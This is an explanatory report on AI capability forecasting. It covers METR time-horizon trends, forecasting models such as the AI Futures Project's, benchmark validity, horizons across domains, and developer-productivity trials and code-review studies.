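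If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, that could make the failure rate appear to rise even if models don't get worse as they go on. Zhao tested two fairly small models on an artificial problem, so the size of the effect may be quite different for software work. To measure the effect there, testers would have to give models shorter and longer versions of the same task and record both whether each run is still correct at a fixed point and whether it succeeds in the end.

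## Whether the trend is real and will continue

METR's original fit shows that the best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Better measurements of those models would only make that figure more exact. Extending the trend to 2028 also requires assuming that whatever made horizons grow will keep working equally well, which past results can make more plausible but can't establish.

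METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon from 16 hours, the longest METR could measure reliably in May 2026, takes log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings. That is about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, the figure from METR's November 2026 update, and about 24 months if each takes seven. Recent models already have a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. That leaves 2.1 doublings, which would take 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, an 80% horizon of one month takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings, which adds 7 to 9 months at the faster rate.

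### Why growth might continue

METR's horizons doubled more than 11 times between GPT-2 and o3, while companies changed both the size of their models and the way they trained them. A trend that has lasted through such changes is less likely to depend on any one of them. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily too, following a nearly straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the index and the horizons are both weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, so their agreement is weak evidence of progress on other kinds of work.

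Companies are also spending much more on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Newer chips let companies do more with the same money. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

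Spending can't grow this fast for long. Anthropic is spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and two more years of fourfold growth would bring that to $640 billion. Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. METR's horizons grew faster over the same period, so extra computing power can't fully explain their growth.

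### Why growth might slow

Much of the recent gain probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could expand it quickly at first because it used little of their computing power. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can do ten times as much of it by spending 9% more. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase requires a total training budget 5.5 times as large.

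For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no return to seven-month doublings. However, the tasks have changed, so the figure can't rule out a smaller slowdown.

Longer tasks may also require different abilities. According to METR's note on the limits of its study, every task in the original suite was self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work with others. Training by reinforcement learning may also suit such projects less well. Newsroom America describes it as harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A model can get thousands of graded attempts at a one-hour programming problem in a day, but a research decision may take a year to show results.

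### Exponential, faster and levelling curves

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slower if each takes more. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

T·(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, or simply nT if r is 1. The table shows how long it would take to reach three horizons from 40 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

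| Length of each new doubling | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter than the last (r = 0.8) | 7 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| Same as the last (r = 1) | 7 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| 25% longer than the last (r = 1.25) | 8 months | 36 months | 92 months |

All three curves reach a one-month horizon at nearly the same time, so it would be hard to tell them apart using measurements up to that point. But they reach the ten-year horizon at dates more than six years apart. With r = 0.8, even infinitely many doublings take only 3.6 / 0.2 = 18 months.

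An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it usually failed. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and METR accepts this as a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, though it doesn't show when. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thinks the change will matter little until models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He argues that people who can manage a project of a few months already have the skills for one of several years, but that being able to do a week's task is not enough for a project of several months.

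Growth could also speed up because AI helps to build better AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. It is uncertain whether the speed-up will compound, because better AI may not remove other limits on research, such as the supply of chips.

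A curve that levels off can be just as hard to recognise in advance. If x is the horizon on an exponential curve and L is a permanent ceiling, a simple S-shaped curve is

h = x / (1 + x/L)

A horizon at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential trend. At half the ceiling, it is a factor of 2 below, which is about the usual uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. Horizons could therefore be one doubling away from a permanent limit before any single measurement clearly showed the slowdown. Several models in a row below the trend would show it sooner.

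### How one setting moved a forecast by 22 years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The model predicts when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model then calculated how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) that horizon would require, and when a company would have that much compute.

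One setting, the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor, determines how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. It works much like r in the table. According to METR's note, changing this setting alone can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value. A forecast from this model therefore depends on judgment about future growth as well as measurements of past growth.

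Judgment also influenced the group's revisions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, after METR published a faster trend and new models kept up with it. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction removes 1.6 doublings of four months each, which accounts for about six months of the change in his median.

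By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2028. This method avoids having to estimate the required horizon, but present uplift is hard to measure.

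The group's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), concerns a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

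Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They have followed the subject closely and their new date is a serious forecast, but it depends on one uncertain estimate at one company and is not an extension of METR's graph.

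### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2025, METR reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every seven months, but growth soon outpaced that trend. Over the next nine months the trend implied growth of about 2.4 times, while horizons grew about sixfold. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, it gives between five and six hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR puts recent models such as Astra at about a week. In the original report, METR also mentioned that doublings might have sped up to one every three to five months, which gives roughly 12 to 67 hours. METR had good reason to distrust this faster trend because it was based on so few models, but it predicted later horizons better than the seven-month trend did.

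Greenblatt's August 2025 review shows that a careful reading of the newest data can also mislead. He estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But he thought the 2025 speed-up might be a single jump with the release of o3, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. GPT-5 had also just come out without the large gains he had considered possible. He therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028.

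Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a doubling time of 170 days gives a horizon of about 12 hours by September 2026. At the latest measured rate, horizons will reach two working weeks early in 2027, most of a year before Greenblatt expected. A commenter asked at the time whether the review put too much weight on a single model. Some of Greenblatt's other forecasts are still open. He gave about a 25% chance that models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require an average doubling time of 96 days.

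In January 2026 Cotra based her forecast on a best horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend would have brought it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so the November result is at the upper end of her range.

| Forecast | Expected horizon in late 2026 |
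|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, March 2025 | 5 to 6 hours |
| Redwood Research, August 2025 | about 12 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours |
| METR's result, November 2026 | about 40 hours |

Later forecasts came closer partly because they extended less far into the future. The comparison is also rough, because METR used a different set of tasks to obtain the last figure.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start building the software they now buy, provides a more systematic check. It fitted a trend to the frontier models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025 and used it to predict the horizons of the eight frontier models that followed. All eight exceeded the prediction, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the recent rate of growth.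 One lasting speed-up in early 2025 would have lifted every later model above the trend, so these are not eight independent confirmations.

Malo and colleagues also made new projections from METR's data on models up to April 2026. Task length has doubled every 129 days since 2023, and that trend reaches a working week around December 2026 and a working month around September 2027. The trend since 2019 reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. METR's November result is close to the first projection and about a year ahead of the second. For 80% success on month-long tasks, the two trends give September 2028 and August 2030. The published ranges for such dates are too narrow because they account for uncertainty about which models to include in the trend, but not about METR's choice of tasks.

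Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of rapid progress. Forecasters who gave recent data more weight than the long-run trend have been more accurate so far, but the record covers less than two years, during which growth mostly sped up. If growth slowed, the same approach would overestimate progress.

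### How to detect an acceleration

A curve that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit doesn't show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI instead tested how well curves predicted later results. For each of four measures of capability, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest models only and compared their predictions with the results of later models. It repeated this test, adding one more model to the data each time, and ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI converted METR's horizons to logarithms, so a straight line on that measure represents ordinary exponential growth.

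Epoch AI also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the period, would change which curve ranked first. Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so it repeated the analysis with a value for every day, using straight lines to fill the gaps between releases.

On the three measures where progress had sped up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well, and they give very different forecasts. The test also can't identify the cause of the speedup, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time as they introduced reasoning models.

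Even the date and size of the speed-up depend on the measure. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 on its own index, but by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizons.

Researchers might detect new speed-ups sooner by combining many benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, their method reliably detected it within two to three months. That would be fast enough to give some warning if AI began to accelerate its own development. But the simulation covered only a single abrupt change, and a real acceleration may be gradual.

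The value of such a warning also depends on how often the method gives false alarms. Suppose it reports an acceleration in 40% of the cases where there is none and never misses a real one. A warning is then 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely with an acceleration as without one, so a reader who began at even odds should be about 71% confident that the acceleration is real.

### The capabilities index in late 2026

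Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index may have accelerated again in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI had fitted a trend of 14 points a year to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The best models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. The reasoning-model trend predicts a score of about 168 for 9 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and it scored 174. The previous record, 169 by GPT-6 Astra, was also above the trend line.

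Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, which shifted most strong models' scores by about a point, so whether 174 falls just inside or just outside the interval means little.

The estimated rate depends on which models one compares. The record rose at 28 points a year, twice the earlier rate, between Claude Fable 5 in June (162.5) and Fable 5.2 in November. It rose at about 17 points a year, only a little faster than before, between GPT-5.5 Pro in April (161.7) and GPT-6 Astra in September.

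If the rate had doubled in September, Fable 5.2 would have scored less than three points above the line, rather than six. An earlier doubling could explain all six points, but two of the strongest models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored about two points below the line. A sudden jump therefore fits these scores at least as well as a lasting change in the rate. This explanation calls for caution, though, because Greenblatt explained o3 in a similar way and growth stayed fast after that jump.

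Further releases should show which explanation is right. The record will be about 181 in May 2027 if Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump and progress continues at 14 points a year, or about 188 if the rate has doubled.

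## Whether results hold for other kinds of tasks

Almost all the tasks behind METR's trend come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. However long the trend lasts, it supports a forecast about management, nursing or scientific research only if progress carries over to tasks that METR didn't test. Models are also improving quickly in most other domains with usable data, but from very different starting points. There is much less evidence about work that only an expert can judge.

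### Tests that cover less than their names suggest

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Suppose a test called World Knowledge has 90 questions about Europe and North America and 10 about everywhere else. A model that answers 81 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 correctly scores 85. The next model gets 86 and 4, so it scores 90 even though it did no better on questions about the rest of the world. The scores are a fair measure of knowledge about Europe and North America, but not of world knowledge, which the test is named for.

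*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) warns about real tests of this kind, citing an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men or Western places. The title of METR's own study was too broad at first. It was *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the later version changed "Long Tasks" to "Long Software Tasks".

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to find out how carefully designers define and test what they measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened the abstracts, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts rejected 77 of those and answered 21 questions about each of the rest.

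| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it tests | 78% |
| It uses a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The paper compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| It offers some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| It uses statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16% |

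Many benchmarks reuse questions from human exams, such as AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model that knows the answer can fail by getting the format wrong.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers often disagreed. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before METR's study came out. Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Bean and colleagues recorded what the papers reported, and a benchmark can measure an ability well even if its designers never wrote down the evidence.

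Comparing tests can provide evidence about whether results hold for other kinds of tasks. A test's scores should agree with scores from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The close match between METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index is evidence of convergent validity, though mainly for programming and mathematics.

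### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. For many of them, only one overall score per model is available. In those cases METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own study, with a slope β of about 0.6, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take people 4 minutes and the other half take 64, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 16 minutes.

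In mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of that group. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to navigate a screen and click on things, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. OSWorld's developers found that 75% of failures on their benchmark, one of the two for computer use, involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking may therefore explain much of the gap, although METR doubts that it explains the low scores on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying code.

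Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR had to use a different method for driving, so the comparison is rough. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

### A lower level or a slower rate

Computer use had a lower level than software, while self-driving had a slower rate. If a domain's horizon is k times shorter but doubles in the same time T, the domain is behind by

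T·log₂(k)

With a doubling time of 4 months, a horizon 50 times shorter means a delay of about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The delay stays the same as long as both horizons keep doubling at that rate, but it grows if the computer-use horizon doubles more slowly.

The table follows three invented domains.

| Domain | Horizon now | After 20 months | After 40 months |
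|---|---|---|---|
| High level, doubles every 4 months | 100 minutes | 53 hours | 1,707 hours |
| Low level, doubles every 4 months | 2 minutes | 64 minutes | 34 hours |
| High level, doubles every 20 months | 100 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The domain that starts at 2 minutes overtakes the slower-improving one after about 28 months. A weak result today is therefore a poor predictor of which jobs AI will take longest to learn, unless we also know how fast results are improving.

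OSWorld scores did rise quickly afterwards. In May 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gave the best score as 42.5%, compared with about 73% for people, who typically needed a little under two minutes per task. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey put the best model at 66.3%, a large gain, though Ho had expected more than 85% by the end of 2025.

These results cover a small part of the economy. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the US are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks hardly test the skills either one needs. Benchmark designers may also prefer domains where they expect progress soon, which would leave domains with slower progress out of the data. In METR's January 2026 note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes on one physical task, making coffee.

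The individual estimates are also noisy. Several benchmarks had no human timings, and for one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how long they take by solving some of the practice questions himself. Errors like these could easily change a horizon by a factor of two, but they are unlikely to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap.

A long time horizon in one domain need not mean long horizons in others. Ho illustrates this with an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Anyone who had measured time horizons with chess in the early 1990s would have found that computers could already do tasks lasting hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but computers clearly played chess far better than they did most other things. The example doesn't show that METR's trend is equally narrow, because software is a much broader domain than chess and today's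 models are good at more than one kind of task.

### When longer or dearer tasks aren't harder

Models generally fail more often on METR's longer tasks, but this pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR expected a job's price to be a proxy for its length, since clients should pay more for jobs that take longer. But price didn't correlate significantly with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. In the January 2026 note, one of the original METR study's main authors still couldn't explain this.

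Prices may depend on things other than working time, such as how urgently a client needs the job done, in which case the result doesn't undermine METR's method. If prices do depend mainly on working time, the result is more worrying, because these jobs resemble the software tasks on which METR found a strong link between length and difficulty. Either way, it would be a mistake to say that a model can do freelance jobs "worth up to $1,000" because it succeeds on half of the jobs at that price, since it might do just as well on more expensive ones.

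Video length is another poor measure of difficulty, because a question about a long video may concern only a few moments, and a person can skip to them. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure is of little use for judging the model.

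METR tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect of video length on the success rate. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a viewer needs to answer the question. Even the length of those parts made little or no difference to the success rate. For tasks like these, METR recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers. Progress on them can still be fast, but a doubling time in hours isn't a meaningful way to measure it.

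### Messy tasks

Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. METR's researchers listed 16 properties that could make real tasks harder for models than test tasks, such as an environment that changes while the model works, or scoring that isn't purely automatic. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

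*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. On HCAST, each additional property that made a task messy lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks with two such properties would succeed on about 28% of equally long tasks with six.

Witkin thinks the results on the messier half of the tasks should have been the study's headline. They are more informative than the average over all tasks for a reader who wants to know how much real work models could do in 2025. But the researchers also found that success rates had risen about as fast on the messier half as on the other, with no sign of a plateau. Models did worse on messier tasks but didn't clearly improve more slowly on them, at least up to a messiness score of 8. METR had no tasks as messy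 as writing a research paper, so we can't tell from this comparison whether models improved as fast on work like that.

Missing context is a common reason why a short task is hard for a model. Models write fluently, and most emails take a person much less than an hour to write. But Ho looked through a year of received emails and found that a good reply often depended on earlier conversations or personal preferences, which a model would not have access to. A better model would still lack this context unless its users supplied it, for example by giving it a record of a meeting.

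It is still difficult to predict which tasks will be hard for models. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of model runs to test several explanations for why models are much better at some tasks than others, and found little support for any of them. It attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, but also suggests that simple, measurable properties of tasks may not explain the pattern.

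### Why training favours verifiable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A program can grade millions of solutions to programming problems at very little cost, but on a task such as proposing a research project, an expert may have to read every attempt. If each one takes half an hour and the expert is paid $100 an hour, 100,000 grades cost $5 million. Experts will also disagree about some proposals, and a model trained on their grades may learn what impresses them instead of what leads to good research.

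Benchmarks also tend to use verifiable tasks, so METR expects nearly all benchmarks to be easier for models than real tasks in the same domain, even if no answers have leaked.

METR doesn't know whether real tasks are harder by a constant factor or the gap is growing. In a discussion below Ho's article, one commenter expected slower progress on benchmarks that reflect economic value more closely. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. If Kwa is right and horizons on real tasks are ten times shorter, progress on those tasks is 3.3 doublings behind METR's graph, or about a year at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If the commenter is right, the graph's dates for real tasks are too early by a growing amount.

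Epoch AI has weak evidence that progress depends on what companies train for. It found a speed-up on every measure except the coding test WeirdML V2, which uses a set-up that companies have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

Training on verifiable tasks may still improve judgment. A model that learns to check its own code might also become better at checking an argument. Researchers have to test judgment directly to find out how much of the improvement carries over.

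### METR's judgment tasks

METR saw a difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks when it tested Anthropic's models in 2026. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered most. METR (2026) found that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

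The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tests judgment in work related to AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But the designs had improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's bar must therefore be lower than its standard for a design it would use.

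The two ratings show progress over the year, but we can't use them to calculate a doubling time or tell whether progress is speeding up. The lack of useful designs also doesn't show how far models are from producing one. A model that produced a useful design one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of producing none in 20 independent attempts.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of conceptual reasoning based on *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes that dataset, which contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including clarity, correctness and overall quality. A model scores the same critiques, and the test measures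 how far its ratings are from the human ones.

The overall rating accounts for half of the error. If the person rates a critique 0.8 overall and the model rates it 0.4, and they agree on everything else, the error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This makes judgment measurable, but only by treating the human rating as correct. A model with better judgment than the rater would lose points wherever they disagreed. Construct validity is therefore harder to establish here than for a programming task, where a program either works or doesn't.

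Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. METR has only a few judgment tasks so far. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

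## What happens when models do real work

METR's judgment tasks are still tests that researchers wrote for models. In a real job, people spend time deciding what to give a model, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Experiments and company records from 2025 and 2026 show how much of the gains on benchmarks remains after accounting for that time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and AI research.

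### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

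The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so some slowdown is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR's time-horizon study had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and at first sight the two results conflict. But a model can complete half of all 50-minute tasks and still slow people down. Suppose that trying the model costs a developer c minutes of writing instructions, waiting and checking. The model succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the developer does the task by hand in t minutes. The expected time is

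c + (1 − p)·t

which is less than t only if c is less than p·t. With p at 50% and t at 50 minutes, the model saves time if trying it costs less than 25 minutes.

The limit on prompting and checking time is much lower for an expert, because time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers. A maintainer who needs only 10 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer 50 saves time only if prompting and checking take less than 5 minutes. The developers in the trial knew their projects that well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools.

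The trial is therefore weak evidence about programmers who are new to a project and about the tools of late 2026. Its finding about self-assessment is more useful today. People who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them, so surveys that ask how much AI helps need to be checked against other evidence.

### Why the 2026 follow-up gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

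Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do even some of their tasks without AI, and some refused to join for that reason. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Keeping some tasks out of a trial could hide a real gain. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

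Two other changes made the figures harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part. Some developers had also begun running several agents at once on different tasks, which makes it unclear how much time to count toward each task.

So the follow-up showed that the first trial's result no longer describes current tools, but it gave no reliable new estimate. METR thought that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The developers' refusal to work without AI supports this view, although developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

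### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In most software projects, once the code runs, the programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests and leaves out this decision. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined how much difference that makes.

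Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by models that came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all accepted at the time. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes, because reviewers differ and standards change. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, half of 68%, its adjusted score is 50%.

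Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when the automatic grader did. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others worked but were badly written, and better tests could hardly catch that.

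The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code and resubmit it. Some of the rejected fixes may have needed only a small change. The check counts only the fixes a maintainer could accept unchanged, which are fewer than the models could achieve with a reviewer's help.

METR also found that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. If this difference is real, the benchmark also overstates the rate of progress, which would matter more than the difference in level. METR considers the finding only suggestive, and four reviewers are too few to establish it.

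### More code, but fewer extra releases

Companies care less about a single task than about how much software they produce. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. (A constant share of twice as many changes is still twice as many reversals.)

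Code review became the bottleneck. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many in total as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without any comment. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers, not by making them faster.

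MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Both studies can be right, because a pull request is an early step towards a release. Suppose that writing code takes a share s of the work behind each release, that AI makes this part k times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

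1 / (1 − s + s/k)

An increase of 180% means that coding is 2.8 times as fast (k = 2.8). If coding makes up 36% of the work (s = 36%), releases rise by 30%, as in the study. Under the same assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because it would leave the other 64% of the work, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users.

This is one of several possible explanations. Developers may split the same work into more pieces, start more projects they never finish, or put more into each release. The 180% figure is the top of a range, so comparing it with 30% gives the widest gap. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, as the flat downloads suggest, although a better version of a program can help existing users without attracting new ones.

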